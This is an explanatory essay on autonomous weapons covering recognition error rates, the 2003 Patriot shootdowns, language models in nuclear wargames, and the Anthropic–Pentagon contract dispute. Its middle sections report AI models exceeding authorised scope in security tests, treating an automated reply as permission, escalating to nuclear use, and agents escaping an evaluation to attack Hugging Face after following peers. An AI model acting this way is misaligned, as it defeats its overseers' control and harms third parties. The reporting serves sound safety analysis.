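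The sceptic feared that campaigning would mostly restrain democracies, where public opinion matters, and leave their rivals free to build what they liked. Aguirre replied that a country has to be willing in principle to give up a weapon before it can agree with others to do so. Both could be right, and campaigners can reduce the danger by asking governments to negotiate a treaty that binds all sides rather than asking their own government to disarm alone.

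Ruhl made his judgement about tractability in 2022. The CCW's experts have since finished their 2024–2026 mandate, and in November 2026 the Review Conference gave them a new one to work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028. This gives campaigners a better opportunity than they had in 2022, but the main military powers are still opposed. A donor who mainly wants to prevent nuclear war should therefore probably fund talks between those powers first. For someone who mainly wants to protect civilians from governments that would use swarms deliberately, such talks are a poor substitute for a ban, even if a ban is less likely.

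## Can an autonomous weapon be relied on to do what its commanders intend?

Commanders can rely on some autonomous weapons. A gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship rarely has anything else to hit by mistake. A drone that searches a town for military trucks is much less dependable. Commanders also have little reason so far to let a language model run an attack.

The drone and the language model go wrong in different ways. The drone depends on recognition software, which only labels what is in an image or radar signal, for example "tank, 94 per cent likely". The software makes no plans, so it can't look for an unauthorised way to win a battle. The drone can still do something its commanders don't intend if engineers trained the software to find the wrong thing, if the software meets something unlike its training examples, or if an enemy fools it.

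A general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, takes instructions in ordinary words, makes a plan and can operate other software to carry it out. It shares the weaknesses of recognition software. It can also misread an instruction, present false information as fact, give a different answer when someone repeats a question, or pursue its task by means that nobody authorised.

Armies would use models of this size at headquarters, not on small drones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones. The paper predicts that frontier models will become part of such tools, because defence contractors have partnered with the companies that make them. A language model could then select which road to attack, and recognition software on the drone would select which truck to hit there.

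### From the order to the strike

Suppose a colonel wants to stop ammunition from reaching an enemy brigade before dawn, and plans to release 20 drones along its supply road.

A commander's drones can't search for ammunition, because their cameras can't see inside a truck. Her staff have to choose a target the sensors can detect, such as heavy trucks driving north after dark. The drones could then follow their programming perfectly and still burn a truck full of grain while letting a van full of shells through.

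Whether that counts as doing what she intended depends on what "intended" means. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. The colonel's instruction was to hit heavy trucks, and her goal was to stop the ammunition. Großmann wants people to judge a system against a target they fixed beforehand, because otherwise they can describe almost any bad result as unintended. That is a good rule for weapons, because a colonel who never told her staff to exclude civilian lorries shouldn't be able to blame the software afterwards.

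A commander's orders include things an autonomous weapon must not do. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) defines alignment for military AI to cover ethical limits and rules of engagement as well as the goal. In its example, a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, has to respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not search "creatively" outside its authorisation. Someone has to turn each of these limits into code, as well as the goal.

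The software then has to recognise a heavy truck on a real road. Browne and Bailey warn that a recogniser can do very well in clear weather and fail in fog, and that one trained mostly on desert may do poorly in jungle. Mechanical parts tend to fail in predictable ways, but it is hard to predict which scenes will make a neural network fail. The US Defense Department rates new technology from 1 to 9, and a system reaches 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey argue that an AI system could pass that stage and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. If the colonel's drones were trained on summer footage, she would learn more from one trial in the snow than from another 50 in July.

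An enemy will try to cause the kind of mistakes that snow causes by accident. Armies used dummy tanks long before recognition software existed, and human gunners fall for them too. But a soldier who has wasted a missile on a plywood truck can warn others by radio. The drones' software will keep making the same mistake until engineers retrain it, so an enemy who finds a trick that works can repeat it. Accuracy figures from tests without an opponent therefore probably overstate how well a weapon will do in war.

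Even a weapon that identifies targets perfectly can carry out an order that its commander no longer wants. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour takes 15 minutes to reach a group of trucks 20 kilometres away. In that time the two sides could agree a ceasefire, or the drivers could abandon the trucks and refugees could climb in. The commander can call off the attack if there is still a radio link, but a link is least likely where jamming makes autonomy most useful. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them back.

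### Why 99 per cent accuracy is not enough

Suppose a recogniser is right 99 per cent of the time, both on lawful targets and on everything else. It scans 10,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets and the rest are cars, tractors, buses and sheds.

| | Objects scanned | Objects flagged as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 50 | 49.5 (99% of 50) |
| Everything else | 9,950 | 99.5 (1% of 9,950) |
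| Total | 10,000 | 149 |

The recogniser flags about 149 objects, and about 99 of them are not targets. Each flag therefore has a 33 per cent chance of being right, though an officer who hears that the software is "99 per cent accurate" may well assume the chance is 99 per cent. Non-targets outnumber targets by 199 to 1, so a small error rate on non-targets produces more flags than a high success rate on targets.

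Better engineering could fix this, but for nine in ten flags to be right, the software would have to cut its mistakes from one in 100 non-targets to about one in 1,800.

Changing where the weapon searches is often easier than improving its software. If the same recogniser scans 100 objects in an empty desert, and 50 of them belong to an armoured column, it flags on average 49.5 targets and half a non-target, so 99 per cent of its flags are right. Nobody can therefore say how often a weapon will attack the wrong thing without knowing where an army will use it.

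A second check also helps, provided it makes different mistakes from the first. If the checks were independent and each was 99 per cent accurate, only about one of the 99 false flags would pass the second check. But if the second check runs the same software on a similar image, a tractor that looked like a rocket launcher the first time will probably look like one again.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

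During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British inquiry found the criteria for this classification too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The aircraft's identification equipment also seems to have failed, so the Patriot received no signal that the aircraft was friendly. The battery had deployed without its full communications equipment, which made it harder for the crew to check with anyone else. Their training had concentrated on reacting quickly to general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The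 crew could have held fire, but they believed a missile was coming towards them and had very little time to decide. In the second case, the system wrongly classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that Patriot crews worked with a largely automatic system and that the army had trained them to trust it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, so batteries potentially had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, a system that wrongly fired once in a million would still have shot down two. The batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against their own side, even though the error rate per aircraft was tiny.

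The Patriot of 2003 had none of today's neural networks, so these cases are weak evidence of how well current software recognises aircraft. They are better evidence of how well people supervise such software, because a trained crew with the power to refuse did not stop its mistake, and the second shootdown came ten days after the first.

### One fault in a thousand weapons

An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors will happen separately or all at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong vehicle on a given day, and their mistakes are independent. On average there will be ten wrong attacks. The chance of more than 20 is below one in 500, and the chance of 1,000 is practically zero.

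Now suppose that 1,000 drones run the same software, whose one fault is that it mistakes buses for troop carriers whenever the sun is low and the road is wet. These conditions occur on 1 per cent of days, and then every drone that is flying attacks a bus. The average is still ten wrong attacks a day (1,000 × 0.01), but all 1,000 attacks happen on one day in every 100.

One day with 1,000 mistakes is worse than a hundred days with ten each, even though the total is the same. After a soldier's first mistake, his commander can investigate and warn the others, but if 1,000 drones strike within a few minutes, there is no time to learn from the first. The country whose buses were hit may reasonably conclude that the attack was deliberate, which makes retaliation more likely. And if the enemy works out what triggers the fault, it may be able to choose when the drones fail.

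A shared fault is also easy to miss in testing. An army that tests its drones on 100 randomly chosen days has a 37 per cent chance of never meeting the conditions that trigger this fault (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). Flying all 1,000 drones on each of those days wouldn't help, because they would all succeed or fail together. The army needs to test in more varied conditions.

Real weapons would rarely fail this uniformly, since they fly over different roads and encounter different conditions. Human errors aren't fully independent either. Soldiers share training and rumours, and an unlawful order can lead a whole company to commit the same crime. Identical software has an advantage because once engineers find the fault, they can correct it in every drone with one update, while nobody can correct 1,000 soldiers overnight. That makes identical weapons safer in the long run if the first failure is small enough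 to survive and learn from. An army can make a small first failure more likely by releasing a few weapons at a time, or by using different recognition software in different units.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model at headquarters could influence many more decisions than the recognition software on one drone. Most research on how such models would behave in a war uses simulations. In a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear escalation was rare.

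In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, but none ever chose one, even when losing badly.

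In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost every game. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Anyone who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have considered it cautious. The summer footage example showed the same problem, with snow as the unfamiliar condition instead of a deadline.

Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice further. In one case, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

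These results support only cautious conclusions. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and have game-like victory conditions. The games with deadlines also had different plots from the others, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the plots. A model that is playing to win may behave differently from one that advises a real government.

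A larger and more recent test found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. The model most likely to recommend actual use, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 1.9 per cent of answers.

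Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 per cent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted 16 turns on average. A 1.9 per cent chance on each turn would become about a 26 per cent chance over 16 independent turns. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the models and from the pressure of playing against an opponent who is also escalating.

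The most worrying result for a commander may be that the models' answers were inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. A staff officer who asked such a model for advice would often get a different recommendation on asking again, but could not know this from a single answer. Human advisers disagree too, and the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary.

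Details that should be irrelevant, such as language, can also change what a model does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which a nuclear-armed country could destroy an opponent that had no means of retaliating. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

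Touchent deliberately left morality out of the instructions and told the models that their leaders expected them to win, so the launch rates are weak evidence about real wars. The difference between languages is more informative because the strategic situation was the same in each. If an American and a Japanese officer gave the same model the same facts in their own languages, they might unintentionally get opposite advice.

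These experiments, like the Rivera wargame, are relevant to software that advises commanders but have almost no bearing on a drone looking for a truck.

### Models that go beyond their orders

An officer can still reject bad advice, but it is harder to stop a model that acts by itself and exceeds its instructions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to exceed its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted something out of scope or explicitly prohibited in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

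AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its public release. Astra was supposed to attack only certain systems, but in 29.2 per cent of runs it completed a supply-chain attack outside that scope, tampering with software that other people would go on to install. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

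Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply. Military command software could similarly ask whether it may attack a second convoy, receive a standard acknowledgement, and proceed.

OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra were more favourable. The company reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, gives the numbers as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or roughly one task in 1,600 against one in 740.

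Both findings can be true. OpenAI's simulation consisted mostly of ordinary work, where a model seldom has much to gain by going outside its scope. AISI gave the models a hacking task and switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Astra may therefore behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when an unauthorised attack would help it succeed. A commander should care more about the second case, because wars contain many tasks that are hard to complete within the rules.

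Sometimes the people giving the instructions share the blame. In an earlier exercise, which AISI says covered seven models and 122 runs, AISI meant the models to attack only a simulated network but gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the network. OpenAI explains that nobody had told the models explicitly how they could and could not use the internet access, and AISI considers this a possible cause. The colonel's staff made the same sort of omission when they forgot to exclude grain lorries.

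Better instructions would not have prevented the most serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. The agents influenced one another through messages, so their failures were correlated in a way that the failures of separate recognisers on separate drones would not be.

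The percentages do not apply directly to weapons. AISI tested one kind of hacking task without the usual safeguards, and it considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A small drone's recogniser can't act as the models did, because it only labels images. The evidence is most relevant to the software weapons that worry Dubber and Lazar, because those would do roughly what the models did in the tests. It is also relevant to any command system in which a language model can give orders to drones. Anthropic has said that frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

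A written boundary may not stop a capable model, and that does carry over to weapons. An army that wants a firm limit needs a barrier outside the model, such as a separate circuit that physically prevents a launcher from firing. AISI thinks that isolating and monitoring models may be necessary, but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve. Models are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. That test measured ability, so it doesn't show whether the newer models stay within their orders.

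### Ten seconds to approve a strike

Requiring a person to approve each attack may not make up for unreliable software, because someone can press a button without having much control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for real control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine, to respond to the reasons of those who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the colonel would want to spare a truck full of refugees, the system must not attack it. It doesn't matter whether the software, an operator or a rule against flying there prevents the attack.

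The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can justifiably hold them responsible for the outcome. Both conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

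Suppose an operator sees a blurred image with a red box around a vehicle and has ten seconds to approve or refuse a strike. Tracking fails if he would approve a tractor as readily as a rocket launcher, because his decision then doesn't depend on what is in the box. Tracing probably fails too if he thinks each flag is 99 per cent likely to be right when the real figure is 33 per cent. Although he is a human in the loop, it would be fairer to give most of the blame to the officer who set the ten-second limit and knew the true error rate.

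Suppose such an operator reviews the 149 flags from the earlier example and rejects 60 per cent of the false ones, while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of the real targets. That leaves about 47 attacks on targets and 40 on other things. He has prevented 60 wrong attacks, but 46 per cent of those that remain are wrong. In the desert, where half the objects are targets, the same recogniser with no operator would make one wrong attack in a hundred.

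The figures for the operator are invented, and a well-trained operator with a clear picture could do much better. Browne and Bailey note that people sometimes trust automation blindly and sometimes reject its advice, depending on the system's presentation and the feedback they get. An army could test an operator by mixing known false targets into his training, and if he approves nearly all of them, his approval isn't a safeguard.

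The Patriot cases show that speed is not the only problem. More time helps operators only if they can use it to get information the software doesn't have. With another minute, the crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had the same misleading classification on the screen and the same poor communications.

This supports people who reply that testing, together with limits on where an autonomous weapon operates, for how long and against what, can make it reliable enough to do what its commanders intend without anyone approving each shot. Even Großmann, who thinks nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions, accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives in restricted ones.

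Each kind of limit deals with a different way of losing the commander's intention:

- A limit on place reduces the number of non-targets that the weapon could mistake for targets.
- A limit on time leaves less opportunity for a ceasefire or a crowd of refugees to make the order out of date.
- A limit on target type lets engineers choose objects that are hard to confuse with anything civilian.

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, benefits from the last of these. According to *Warfare*, Iron Dome's radar identifies an object, and the system then uses features such as direction and speed to decide whether to engage it. These features distinguish a rocket from a civilian object such as a bus. But an aircraft can sometimes look like a missile, as the Tornado did, so even this kind of weapon needs limits on the airspace it covers.

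With tight limits, a weapon can meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions even if nobody approves individual targets. The attack reflects the commander's reasons because she chooses an area that contains only soldiers and a period short enough for that to remain true. She can also answer for the result if she knows how the weapon performed in tests. This gives her real control, probably better than an operator has in ten seconds. Asaro would still object, because no human has considered each death.

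The testing has to be extensive. Browne and Bailey use the term "justified confidence" for trust that rests on evidence, and say that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes a wrong attack in fewer than one of every 1,000 engagements, an army needs about 3,000 independent trials without a single wrong attack (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it then retrains the software, some or all of that evidence no longer applies. The trials also give little evidence of how the weapon will perform in conditions they didn't include, or against an enemy who has since studied it.

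So the reply works for a gun on a ship at sea and for a drone over an isolated trench, where tests can cover nearly everything the weapon will meet. It is much weaker for a drone that hunts vehicles in a city for a day, because tests can't cover everything it might meet and the commander can't know what will be on the street in six hours. Limits can also loosen during a war. An army that is losing may extend a weapon's flight from ten minutes to an hour, or accept a wider range of targets, without repeating the tests.

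How well limits work also depends on the judgment of the person who sets them. If the Ukrainian specialists are right, the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia had fairly narrow limits, but there was an apartment building next to the target area.

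## Whose intentions should an autonomous weapon follow?

Suppose engineers build a drone that always does what its commander intends. It never mistakes a tractor for a tank, and no enemy can fool it. It will also kill soldiers who have surrendered if the commander orders it to.

The order is a war crime, and the commander is clearly responsible for the deaths, so there is no responsibility gap. The drone's records might help a court convict him. But nobody between him and the prisoners was in a position to refuse. The law requires soldiers to disobey obviously criminal orders, and some officers refuse before an order reaches that point. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law on the protesters. He went to prison, and other officers led the soldiers who killed hundreds of people. His refusal didn't prevent the killings, but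 the government had to find officers who would agree. A government with perfectly obedient drones would need far fewer such officers, which is why Davidson and his co-authors worry about coups.

Responsibility for an autonomous weapon could lie with the commander who uses it, the legislature whose laws bind the commander, or the company that built the software. They usually want the same thing, but someone has to decide in advance whose wishes the weapon will follow when they don't.

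### Better alignment can make misuse easier

Many techniques for aligning AI probably also make it easier to misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). They write about AGI, which they define as AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. AGI whose goals differ from its designers' might seize power, because power helps with almost any goal, but AGI that reliably does what people want would give that power to whoever controls it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a milder version of this tradeoff might exist for current systems.

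Their basic argument has three steps:

1. Someone who wants to misuse an AI system for a complicated plan needs it to follow instructions predictably.
2. Alignment techniques make AI systems more predictable and more useful.
3. So, to the extent that these techniques work, they make such plans easier to carry out.

One of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and engineers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful, honest model is as useful to a criminal as to anyone else. Harmlessness training is supposed to prevent such misuse, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can remove its effect.

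A company's engineers can also use these techniques to give a model new goals, and so can a government that coerces them or a thief who steals the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote an admission by the inventors of constitutional AI, a variant in which the feedback comes from a model instead of people, that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Even making a system easy to correct, a common aim of safety research, has this drawback, because a general who can update his drones to stop them attacking buses could also use an update to make buses targets.

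A weapon that follows orders more reliably also carries out more unlawful ones, and the size of this problem depends on who gives the orders. Suppose commanders give 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful, and engineers raise the share that the weapon carries out as intended from 90 to 99 per cent. Mistakes on the 990 lawful orders fall from 99 to 9.9, while the number of unlawful orders carried out rises from 9 to 9.9. The weapon therefore makes 99 fewer mistakes for each additional unlawful order it carries out (89.1 ÷ 0.9), so the improvement is worth having unless carrying out an unlawful order does more than 99 times as much harm as a mistake on a lawful one.

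Better alignment is therefore probably a clear gain when an army rarely gives criminal orders, but it could easily be a loss when a ruler might order his drones to fire into a crowd. The calculation also slightly overstates the benefit of alignment, because it assumes that commanders won't give more criminal orders once they have a weapon that will carry them out.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the tradeoff is inevitable. One way to avoid it is to widen the group whose goals the system serves to include everyone whose interests matter morally, so that no outsiders are left for it to harm. This is hard to apply to a weapon, because the people it attacks have interests too, and a drone designed to give those interests full weight would rarely fire.

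Engineers could also fix a system's goals when they build it, so that later owners can't redirect it. A border drone that could only attack tanks would be useless to a junta that wanted to clear protesters from a square. But it might keep attacking tanks after a ceasefire, because a system with fixed goals becomes misaligned as soon as the people responsible for it change their minds.

Research on robustness looks more promising. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when its inputs are strange or hostile, without giving it new abilities or goals. A more robust weapon would have fewer accidents in fog and give outsiders fewer ways to turn it against its owners.

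Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are most hopeful about governance, such as independent risk assessments before companies release a system, clearer liability for harm, and less frantic competition. They see little reason to think that reducing accidents this way would increase misuse. That seems right for most AI products, but weapons are an exception, because the government that should make the rules may also be the one most likely to misuse the weapon.

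### An order to fire on protesters

Imagine 20 armed drones circling over a square where 5,000 people are protesting against a cancelled election. The interior minister orders the drones to fire. What the drones do next depends on which of three designs the government bought.

Drones of the first design obey their operator, so they fire if the minister orders them to. Everyone knows in advance what the drones will do and who will have to answer for it, but the design doesn't protect the crowd from a bad minister or from a hacker who has stolen the operator's password. A president could countermand the order if he heard about it in time, and a court could convict the minister later if he is still subject to courts.

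Drones of the second design obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order, much as Arkin's "ethical governor" would block a forbidden attack. Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current language models can read laws and reason about them.

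Legislators and judges decide what the law is, but the software has to apply it in the square. It could get the facts wrong, especially if the minister tells it that the protesters are armed. It could also get the law wrong and refuse a legal order. Courts can correct a misreading of the law and engineers can retrain the software, but a drone can fire long before either happens. Training a model to respect the law also might not work, given how often models have exceeded their authorised scope in AISI's tests. And a small drone's recognition software can't read a statute, so a larger model at headquarters would have to do the legal reasoning, or the law would have to be reduced to a few simple rules.

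Drones of the third design follow limits set by their developer. If the company has trained them never to attack people, its executives have made the decision, perhaps years earlier and in another country. They might have set the limit badly, or secretly exempted themselves from it. The company can correct its mistakes in the next version, and an unhappy customer can switch suppliers. The protesters can't vote the executives out, though a legislature could regulate the company.

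A developer's limit may also exist only in a contract. If the company relies on its customer's signed promise not to attack people, the drones will still fire at people when the customer breaks that promise, though the company could then sue.

The designs look different again if the order changes:

| Order | Drones obey their operator | Drones obey the law | Developer trained the drones never to attack people |
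|---|---|---|---|
| The minister orders an illegal attack on unarmed protesters | They fire | They refuse, if they judge the facts and the law correctly | They refuse |
| The minister repeats the order after a decree makes it legal | They fire | They fire, unless they also follow international law | They refuse |
| A police commander orders them to shoot a gunman who is killing protesters | They fire | They fire, if the law allows it | They refuse |
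| The developer orders them to attack the protesters | They ignore the order | They refuse | They refuse, unless the developer built in an exception |

Only the law-following drones both stop the massacre and save people from the gunman. In theory this makes them the best of the three, but they depend on legal judgement that no current weapon has and on a ruler who can't rewrite the law. A developer's blanket limit is cruder, but it requires much less of the software and would still apply after the decree. A country that is seriously worried about its minister would do better not to fly armed drones over its own cities.

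### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have spent most of 2026 fighting over a limit of the third kind.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits were contractual promises, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the department was doing with Claude.

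In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI services contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, continued to exchange draft clauses by email.

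Relations got worse after an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a challenge to the operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

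Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

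Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He also pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, a day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

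### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges reasoned that a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company weighed less than interference with the military's purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

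Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and decided nearly everything in Anthropic's favour. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it didn't apply to a supplier that openly negotiates over its terms. She also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She reasoned that officials who feared sabotage wouldn't have kept seeking a contract with the company or discussed using its new model, Mythos.

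On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas relied on Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority held that this training manipulates how Claude functions, whatever the motive. Katsas didn't doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState).

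Henderson thought that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because the words around it in the statute are "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Otherwise, she warned, any contractor that openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes could be blacklisted by the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) says that, under the majority's reading, even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a supply-chain risk, because it can deny the government access.

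The two rulings conflict more on the facts than on the statutes. Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the department had acted only because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The courts also gave different weight to Claude's past refusals. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

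At least on Lin's findings, neither limit at the centre of the dispute was a trained refusal, which makes the majority's emphasis on training a little odd. The department was partly worried about the future, and Katsas wrote that it "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to block military uses that the contract allowed, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). That worry is reduced by Lin's findings that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and that the department tests every new model before using it.

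The tests don't remove the worry completely. A refusal that Anthropic trained into Claude could first appear months later in a situation nobody had thought to test, just as a drone trained on summer footage could first fail in snow.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

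### Who should set the limits?

Commanders need to know what their tools will do. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. If command software refuses to plan the defence of a base that is under attack, officers may have a few minutes to do by hand a job they no longer practise. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Commanders would not want to depend on such a call during a battle.

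There is also a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. People who oppose autonomous weapons may like his limits but dislike the next executive's. In 2022, by his own account, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. An army with a dozen suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, could do only what all twelve allowed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

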